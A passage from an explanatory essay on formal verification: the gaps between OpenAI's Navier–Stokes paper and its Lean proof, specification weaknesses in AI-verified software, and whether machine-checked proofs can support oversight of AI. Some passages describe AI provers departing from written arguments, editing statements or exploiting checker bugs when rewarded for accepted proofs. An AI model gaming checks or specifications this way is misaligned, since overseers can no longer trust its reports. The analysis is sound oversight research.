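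Bastounis and colleagues attribute this behaviour to how AI systems produce such proofs. The system keeps the theorem statement fixed and revises its code until Lean accepts the proof, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had found a flow that does. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to formalize and verify the result in Lean.

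The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), is 165 pages long. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and its speed becomes unbounded at time 1 while its energy stays bounded. Any flow satisfies the equations if one defines the force as whatever makes them balance. The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth. To do this, OpenAI uses a shrinking vortex and a long series of corrections.

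Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps of this proof with the Lean code. One is Lemma 8.6, which OpenAI uses in the corrections. The lemma shows that every smooth periodic function F of two variables with average zero is the derivative of some function φ in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and it bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F. The bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4 in the paper and up to order m + 5 in the Lean version.

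The extra derivatives control a division. F is a sum of waves, each with a pair of integer frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Undoing the derivative means dividing each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be close to zero. Multiplying this number by √2k₁ + k₁ − k₂ gives 2k₁² − (k₁ − k₂)², an integer that is zero only when both frequencies are. So for k ≠ 0, the divisor's absolute value is at least a constant divided by |k|, and the division enlarges the coefficient by at most a constant times |k|. The powers of |k| then add up as follows.

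| Source of the power of \|k\| | Paper | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decay of F's coefficients | −(m + 4) | −(m + 5) |
| Taking m derivatives of φ | +m | +m |
| Dividing by a small number | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | −4 |

In two dimensions the sum over all waves converges if the total is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a fifth because it applies a general lemma that requires four, and the division requires one more. The bound in the paper therefore looks correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. The difference doesn't affect the blow-up, because F has derivatives of every order and OpenAI's estimates control all of them.

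The other step is in Lemma 10.5. To show that the equations have no well-behaved solution for this force, OpenAI has to prove that any such solution would agree with the constructed flow until the blow-up. The proof takes the difference between the two flows inside a ball of radius R and lets R grow. It needs a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of the ball. With B for the size of the difference inside the ball, A for the size of its gradient, and constants left out, the bounds are:

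| Version | Bound on the pressure term |
| --- | --- |
| Paper | (B + 1)√B / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4) |
| Lean | (√B + 1)(A / R + 1 / R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4) |

The arguments differ as well. In the paper, OpenAI cites a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only an easier special case of that theorem and makes up the difference with an inequality that involves one more derivative, which is where A comes from. The Lean version is stronger than the paper's in one respect, because it holds at every time before the cutoff rather than almost every time.

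Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare, but either one completes the proof because it only has to work in the next step. There, viscosity contributes a term in A² that can absorb any term with a lower power of A. Since B is at most about a constant times A, plus a small remainder, the worst term in both versions is A^(3/2)/R, which the A² term can absorb.

Neither discrepancy reveals a mistake in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claims about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. Some coverage missed this distinction. Dimitrios Amprazis of the Greek site Techmaniacs wrote that the discrepancies cast doubt on the proof's validity.

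The team concludes that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They expect to find more mismatches and, after a preliminary look, consider substantial ones very likely in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. AI makes the search faster. When the team pointed Astra to each of the two steps, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes, although confirming it by hand was slow.

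### What OpenAI said the code was

OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalizations "of the results presented in" the two papers. This most naturally means that OpenAI formalized the main theorems, and the mismatches don't contradict that claim. If Lemma 8.6 also counts as one of the results, the description is slightly wrong.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* claimed more than OpenAI had. It called the code a formalization "of the argument" and said that a machine-checkable proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. This is true of the theorem but not of most of the 165 pages. Quanta Magazine was more careful, reporting that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

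Lean users also tend to focus on the result. None of the four questions in the Xena post is about whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument. Buzzard was explaining when a Lean check is enough to call a theorem correct, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which argument the proof uses.

### Whether a faithful translator is possible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument is about definitions, not proofs. Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

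The algebra is trivial if r exists. With the polynomial 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so N = 1 and r = 1/2. With x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no N exists and the author's remark is about a nonexistent number. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must translate the remark for the first polynomial and refuse to translate it for the second.

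No program can make this decision correctly for every polynomial. The argument goes as follows:

1. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can answer this in every case.
2. Polynomial equations can imitate programs. For every program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. This comes from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem.
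3. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
4. Deciding whether such an input exists is harder than the halting problem. Suppose an oracle could answer any halting question. One could ask it about the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If there isn't, the search would never end. A standard theorem shows that no cleverer use of the oracle avoids this.

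More complicated definitions lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues summarize this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", though their appendix restricts the claim to problems in a particular infinite hierarchy of difficulty.

The mathematics is sound, but it has limited consequences for real translation. The theorem concerns a translator that must be right about every possible text, so a system could translate every existing textbook faithfully and still fail on polynomials constructed to make it fail. In practice, an author who defines "the smallest n such that" normally shows that such an n exists.

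No known human method can tell for every polynomial whether N exists either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human translators to AI ones.

The theorem also assumes that the translator always gives either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a system that may answer "I can't tell". Such a system could, for instance, translate the remark only after finding a Lean proof that N exists. It would then never mistranslate this kind of text, though it would leave some texts untranslated that have faithful translations. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would have to answer "I can't tell" in many cases, and they plan to describe such designs in later papers.

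A more basic objection is that a translator doesn't need to know whether N exists. It can write the remark as "there is a smallest such n, and r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies the identity". A simple program could do this for every polynomial. If there is no such n, the formal statement is false, which is reasonable because the remark wrongly assumes that the number exists. Bertrand Russell analysed phrases such as "the present King of France" this way in 1905. On this view, the statement is easy to translate but hard to prove. Bastounis and colleagues reach their conclusion only because they require the translator to refuse.

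The practical warning about junk values still applies. For x₁ + x₂ − n, mathlib's junk value for an empty set makes N = 0 and r = 1, so Lean accepts the identity. Reviewers can guard against this by requiring any definition of "the smallest n" to include a proof that such an n exists. Lean's `Nat.find` already requires this proof.

The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where every definition referred to something but the Lean proof differed from the written one. It also doesn't explain why faithful translation of whole books has gone badly so far. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of Meta's 26 textbooks and couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error, although Meta had counted 56% of that book's statements as formalized.

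### Who needs the written proof to be right

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, 2026) that "The Clay Problem is settled", since the official problem allows an external force. He added that the main problem, which most experts take to be the version without a force, is still open.

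People working on the version without a force need to know how the blow-up happens. Howlett reports that on 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived external force. Such work depends on an accurate account of the method, and a report that Lean accepted the theorem doesn't provide one. The Lean code contains a complete argument, but Bastounis and colleagues think mathematicians are unlikely to read millions of lines of code to understand a proof.

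Readers who want to reuse a lemma need Lean to have checked a faithful statement of it, but the Lean proof doesn't have to follow the paper's argument. Anyone who applies Lemma 8.6 to a function with only m + 4 derivatives is relying on the paper alone. OpenAI could fix this mismatch by changing m + 4 to m + 5 in the paper or by proving the sharper bound in Lean. Authors could also list the matching Lean theorem beside each lemma in a paper and mark the lemmas that have none.

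A reader who wants to learn the method needs the argument itself to be right. An AI system could write the paper from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that this only reverses the direction of the translation, and someone still has to check it. It does need checking, but if a step in the resulting paper turns out to be wrong, the Lean code already contains a valid version of it.

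Bastounis and colleagues also worry that future AI systems, which learn from mathematical papers, would absorb any wrong proofs that people had accepted because of the Lean code. They quote a September 2026 declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists, who describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. For mathematicians who take that view, a true theorem with a faulty explanation is a poor result. Morrison's request for a Lean proof of the lasagna-module route to the exotic four-sphere fits this view, because Lean had already accepted a proof that the sphere exists.

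## The same gap in verified software

People also use proof assistants to prove that a program meets its specification, the formal description of what the program has to do. A proof checker can't check whether the specification says what was intended, just as it can't check this for a theorem statement.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give a small example, a Lean program that removes the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. Verifying it involves four things:

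| Part | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| Code | A function that takes the array and k and returns a new array |
| Specification | Precondition: k is less than the array's length. Postcondition: the new array is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place to the left |
| Proof | A Lean proof that the output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition |
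| Assumptions about the machine | The compiler, Lean's runtime, the operating system and the processor all do what the code tells them to |

The theorem applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition. If other code requests position 5 of a five-element array, any resulting behavior is consistent with the proof.

### Why a specification is harder to settle

Someone who formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem can compare the Lean statement with a sentence that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries. Mike Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* that most software has no such sentence. The rules a program should obey are often implicit. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes breaches of these rules as harder than usual to find, because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

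Even a short request can have two meanings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers the instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every repeated number and return [1, 3, 4]. A precise specification is easy to write for either reading, but only the user knows which one they meant.

Cryptography is an exception because it has published standards. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt against them. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the code that ships rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard, because engineers have optimized it for particular hardware. Formal verification is very useful here, since people agree on the standard but can't easily see whether the optimized code follows it.

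A specification also has to cover the environment, because a theorem about a running program, unlike one about prime numbers, depends on hardware. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must still trust after a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, including a formal model of the RISC-V processor design, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements.

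Proving theorems about the compiled program instead of its source code can shorten such a list, because a compiler bug then can't invalidate the result. Leip (2026) gives this as a reason for working with x86 machine code in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, although x86 processors are notably harder to model than RISC-V ones.

AI systems can also verify a model of the code rather than the code itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) welcomes this way of finding bugs but points out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If the AI's Lean model differs from the real code, a proof about the model may not hold for the code.

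### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

Suppose someone specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that its output be in order. A routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, and Lean accepts the proof.

```lean
def badSort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
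```

The condition `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that every number in the list is less than or equal to each later one. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so it satisfies the condition.

The specification needs another clause, that the output is a rearrangement of the input. In Lean this is `(badSort xs).Perm xs`, which is false for any nonempty input. It would not be enough to require that the same numbers appear in both lists, as these possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] show:

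| Output | In order? | Same numbers appear? | Rearrangement of the input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [ ] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input leaves exactly one correct output for a list of whole numbers, but it isn't enough for every use of sorting. If an airline sorts passengers by surname, two passengers named Smith can appear in either order, and the airline may care which. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one would satisfy it.

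Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required everything in the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although an empty result always satisfies it. The correct version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

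### Bugs outside the proved part

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to reduce this labor, since a language model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its proof.

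Verified software had bugs before AI wrote any of it. In 2011 researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in its verified optimization passes but found some in its unverified front end. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. Most arose where verified code relied on a false assumption about the unverified code it interacted with.

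The compression program lean-zip is a more recent case. Ten AI agents built this Lean version of the widely used library zlib and proved theorems about it. De Moura announced it under the heading "AI Proved It Correct". One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

This guarantee is useful, but it is weaker than "correct". Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, although they compress nothing and can't read anyone else's zlib files. The agents also proved theorems about parts of the compression format, and lean-zip passed zlib's test suite, so it does more than this theorem requires. A later version of the theorem, presented in Lean's slides, replaces the 1-gigabyte bound with a limit on the size of the output.

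Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, tested lean-zip in April 2026 and described the results on the blog kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 105.8 million runs, it had found two faults:

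| Fault | Where it was | In the proved part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tiny ZIP file that claims to contain exabytes of data crashes the program | lean-zip's archive reader | No, because this module had no theorems |
| A request for nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes of memory produces a tiny block, which the program then overfills | Lean's runtime | No, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works |

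The second fault is an arithmetic error. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for bookkeeping. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore sets aside only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them.

A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either fault, because the archive reader passes on the size claimed in the file without checking it. A specification for the reader could have required this check, which would have blocked both attacks through ZIP files. The runtime bug would still have affected other Lean programs.

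Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result, and it is impressive, but the proofs may explain only part of it. Claude attributed the safety largely to Lean's type system, which also protects unverified Lean programs from many memory errors. Comparing lean-zip with an unverified Lean version of zlib would show how much the proofs added.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

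In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to verify existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library. Claude proved that, within certain limits, some of these programs never fail, whatever the input.

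EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
- **Entry points:** 239 fuzz tests across the 123 libraries.
- **Inputs:** every input under 64 MB.
- **Program:** a single-threaded version compiled for RISC-V, with all the library code it needs built in.
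- **Environment:** a formal model of Linux and the processor, with a fixed amount of memory.

The proofs are written in Rocq, and its kernel checked them. They total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies only to the patched version.

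The proofs don't show that a library gives the right answers. A library whose functions did nothing and returned immediately would usually pass too, except where a fuzz test asserts something about the result. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, or the compiled x86 or ARM versions that most people run. The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, includes the words "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries", which could easily give the impression that Claude proved the libraries correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

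Still, this was a sensible choice of specification. Nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash or corrupt memory, and the existing fuzz tests already check for this. By proving a modest property, the team avoided most of the difficulty of agreeing on a specification. It could prove more where an agreed written specification existed. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. Such a proof rules out a private format that only one program can read, a possibility that lean-zip's round-trip theorem leaves open.

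More ambitious properties require more reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of the reference code for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A human-guided AI agent wrote the specifications, and other agents then had to prove the approved versions. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust. Reading those lines at one per minute would take about 11 working weeks.

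### Testing a specification that an AI system wrote

A specification can be too weak, so that it accepts incorrect programs, or too strong, so that it rejects correct ones. Researchers use the words "sound" and "complete" for the absence of these faults, but they don't agree on which is which:

| Property of the specification | Ye and colleagues | Lahiri |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects every incorrect program | Sound | Complete |
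| Accepts every correct program | Complete | Sound |

VERINA, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, contains 189 programming tasks with human-checked specifications. To grade a new specification, VERINA first uses an AI prover to try to prove it logically equivalent to the human-checked one. If the prover fails, VERINA tests the specification on correct input-output pairs, which it should accept, and deliberately corrupted pairs, which it should reject.

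In the array example, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each of these spoiled outputs breaks a different clause of the postcondition:

| Spoiled output | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| [1, 2, 4] | It is too short |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | An element before position 2 has changed |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | An element after position 2 is wrong |

A specification that accepts [1, 2, 4, 4] must be too weak. Tests can check the precondition in a similar way. If an AI system requires k to be less than the length minus 1, the specification wrongly excludes position 4, the last one. Requiring k to be less than the length plus 1 wrongly allows position 5, which doesn't exist.

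OpenAI's o3, the best model Ye and colleagues tested in 2025, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt, but proved programs correct in only 4.9%. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than a proof, since a specification may still be wrong on untested inputs.

Lahiri recommends a similar method that needs only correct examples, not a reference specification. A program alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. If the task is to find the common elements of [1, 2] and [2, 3], the program might replace the correct answer, [2], with an empty list, which the specification that reviewers called "strong" would accept. The method works only if the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

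The correct examples still have to come from someone who knows what the program is for. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a small study using benchmark problems, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

Another approach is to derive the specification from the code. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that write specifications for C programs and revise them in response to a verifier and a critique. This suits existing software with no written requirements, but if the code has a bug, the agents may write a specification that requires the buggy behavior.

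### When the human specifications are worse

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems. For each one, an AI system writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In 2025, no system completed more than one problem. People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and 15 minutes reviewing it.

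*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, people had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common such mistake was writing "and" where "if … then" belonged. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a correct specification might be "if the list is nonempty, the result is its largest number". With "and", it becomes "the list is nonempty and the result is its largest number", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty.

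AI systems appear to have done much better. An AI agent compared Claude Opus 4.6's specifications with the references and judged that, in Claude's best single run, they were valid for 157 of the 161 problems. Because an AI made these judgments, they are less reliable than the count of faulty references, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning sound. Only 56 of the specifications from that run passed CLEVER's own equivalence test, mostly because the references were wrong or reflected a different reasonable reading of the problem.

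The equivalence test can also pass bad specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, just as any two false statements do. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification to show that it can be satisfied.

Some specifications can't currently be used because they depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. One CLEVER problem asks for a program that computes with the Collatz sequence from any starting number. Verifying the program requires proving that it always finishes, which depends on the Collatz conjecture.

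Most benchmarks for "vericoding", in which AI systems write code together with a proof that it is correct, supply the specification and test only the code and proof. This makes scoring easier, but the supplied specifications may be wrong. Claude proved programs correct against 104 of the reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and 34 of those specifications were faulty.

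## Whether formal verification solves the oversight problem or moves it

Sosso and colleagues could find the faults in CLEVER's specifications because the specifications are short and describe simple tasks. AI systems now also produce work that nobody can fully follow, and the oversight problem is how people can still rely on it.

People already rely on work they don't understand. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and the hospital has records of how earlier patients did. Both safeguards weaken if an AI system is better at a task than anyone who could review its work, or produces more than reviewers can read. Records of past success are also weak evidence about rare failures.

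People can accept a machine-checked proof without understanding it or trusting its author, but they still have to read the formal statement to check that it says what was intended. Optimists think this is much less work than checking the proof, while sceptics think it just moves the oversight problem from the proof to the statement.

### A short statement instead of a long proof

In the best case, people write a short statement, an AI system finds a proof, and nobody reads the proof. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem came close, with one line for people to read and 13 million for the kernel to check.

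Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, note that a statement's length puts no general limit on the length of its shortest proof. More precisely, no program can calculate such a limit for every length. Suppose a program could take any length n and return a number L such that every provable statement of length n has a proof of at most L symbols. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to L symbols. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, so no program can calculate L. Even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are therefore far too long for anyone to read.

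A theorem statement also takes the same effort to read whoever proved it, even if a stronger AI system finds a proof that is harder to follow. This is unusual, because reviewers of ordinary code or legal arguments generally need more skill as the author gets better.

Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed building provably safe AI, would apply machine-checked proofs well beyond mathematics. In a LessWrong discussion of formal verification, he describes an untrusted AI system submitting a design or an action along with a proof that it meets a specified goal. A trusted program checks the proof, and people go ahead only if the proof passes.

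One worry is that somebody has to verify the checker, then whatever verifies the checker, and so on without end. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, answered that the checker is a single program, so people can put a great deal of effort into it. The Lean team's work on con-leche fits this advice. McCarthy also thought a bug was unlikely to make a checker wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. That assumption was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, but it is less so when AI systems search for proofs and developers reward them for every one the checker accepts.

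### What people still have to read

Sceptics reply that the statement is short only if you ignore its definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions run to thousands of lines. Supporters answer that people need to review a definition only once, and then any number of theorems can use it.

This works as long as review keeps up with the supply of new definitions. Hales describes the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, launched in September 2026 by Jared Lichtman, which aims to turn all known mathematics into formal code. Lichtman asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. Mathlib has about one definition for every 25 lines. AI-generated code contains far more proof, but even with only one definition for every 25,000 lines, a trillion lines would contain 40 million definitions, about 400 times as many as mathlib.

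Readers could skip the many definitions that occur only inside proofs. But a better prover also proves more theorems, so the total amount to check can grow even if each statement stays short. If checking one statement takes an hour, a mathematician who checks seven a day would need 20 working weeks to check 700.

Sceptics also point out that AI systems now write the statements as well as the proofs. People can avoid this by setting the goal beforehand, as Anthropic did for Fermat, but only if they already know what they want to prove. If an AI system discovers a theorem nobody had thought of, there is no earlier intended statement for the Lean version to get wrong. But somebody still has to describe the theorem in ordinary language, and a mistake in that description misleads people as badly as a wrong Lean statement would.

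Supporters of formal verification have the weakest reply to the objection that some goals have no agreed formal version. For example, nobody knows how to state in Lean that an AI system does no harm. Supporters suggest proving narrower properties, such as that a program never leaks a cryptographic key. These proofs are worth having, but even a long list of them wouldn't show that a system does no harm, because the list would cover only the harms that somebody thought of.

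### Proofs as a social process

Much of this argument is older than Lean. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail because it lacks the social process by which mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, writes it up and sends it to referees. If the result survives, others restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere.

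Mathematicians find mistakes in one another's proofs, but sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider only after a third group had confirmed the American result.

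De Millo and colleagues thought a program's verification could never go through this process because nobody would want to read it. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of verification with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could only believe it blindly or not at all. They also expected that no real program would ever get that message.

That prediction was wrong. By 2009 Asperti and colleagues could list verified hardware components, optimizing compilers and parts of operating systems. They also revived a reply that Maurer had made in 1979, that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and programmers simply trust the compiler. Even people who admire the paper have doubts about its tone. When Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a collection of classic computer science papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach",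 as Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?*

But two of the paper's objections have held up well. One is that a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Maurer agreed, and divided a correctness proof into a formal step and an informal one, each worthless without the other. Pollack made the same division for mathematics 18 years later.

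The other objection is that proving a program meets its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. When a program fails, programmers usually change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification with the program in mind. After enough such changes, neither is an independent check on the other. Meta's agents had a severe version of this problem because they wrote both the definitions and the proofs.

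Comparator keeps the prover away from the challenge file so that it can't change the theorem statement. But a complete ban on changing the statement would be a mistake, as De Millo and colleagues also thought. People often learn that a statement is wrong when they try to prove it and fail. A sensible rule would let the prover report a suspected error and require a person to approve any change.

The paper's own examples also show that the social process corrects statements as well as proofs. Euler's formula for the vertices, edges and faces of a solid is V − E + F = 2. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians reformulated the theorem for almost two hundred years before its statement stabilized. A proof assistant in the 1750s could have rejected a false version, but mathematicians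 would still have had to decide which solids the theorem should cover.

Mathlib's definitions now go through much the same process. Statements and definitions therefore still need a community of readers, although proofs do not, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues argued.

They also worried about what people do once they believe a system can't fail, a problem they called the "Titanic effect". The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. Any team that stops testing software because it has a proof takes the same risk.

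In a similar essay, *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians know a result only after they have studied it and convinced themselves. This is a fair account of understanding, but oversight requires less. Unlike an expert's opinion, a Lean check can be rerun by anyone with a large enough computer.

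Friedman also recalls explaining a research problem to a famous mathematician, who quickly saw that certain hypotheses were necessary. Friedman and an adviser had taken several months to see this. Checking formal statements for missing conditions takes this kind of skill, which Lean can't supply.

### The gap between a program and a machine

Another well-known attack on program verification concerned the machines that programs run on. In *Program verification*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued that people had confused algorithms with programs running on computers. One can prove facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience and never with certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

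Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in their letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said that nobody in the field promised absolute certainty. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had. Hoare had indeed written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text alone. Fetzer was therefore criticizing a view that a leading researcher had expressed, though few people were defending it by 1989.

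Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin is right that this verifies a real program, but the verification is useless, which is a good reason to ask what the specification was whenever someone calls a program verified.

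The most helpful response came from the logician Jon Barwise, who used the term "Fallacy of Identification" in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. All applied mathematics has a gap between the two. A theorem about a model of a bridge is true of the real bridge only as far as the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. Engineers test the model, and they have good reason to rely on it when its predictions keep turning out to be good. Barwise thinks computers are a favourable case because people build them and understand them fairly well.

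The two sides disagreed less than their letters suggest. In a later online argument, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

McCarthy made the gap concrete with a program that helps to control landings at an airport. The program receives requests to land, detects when an airplane has left the runway, and tells pilots when to land or slow down. McCarthy distinguishes two requirements:

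- The program clears an airplane to land only after it has registered that the previous one is off the runway. One can prove this from the program's text and the rules of its programming language.
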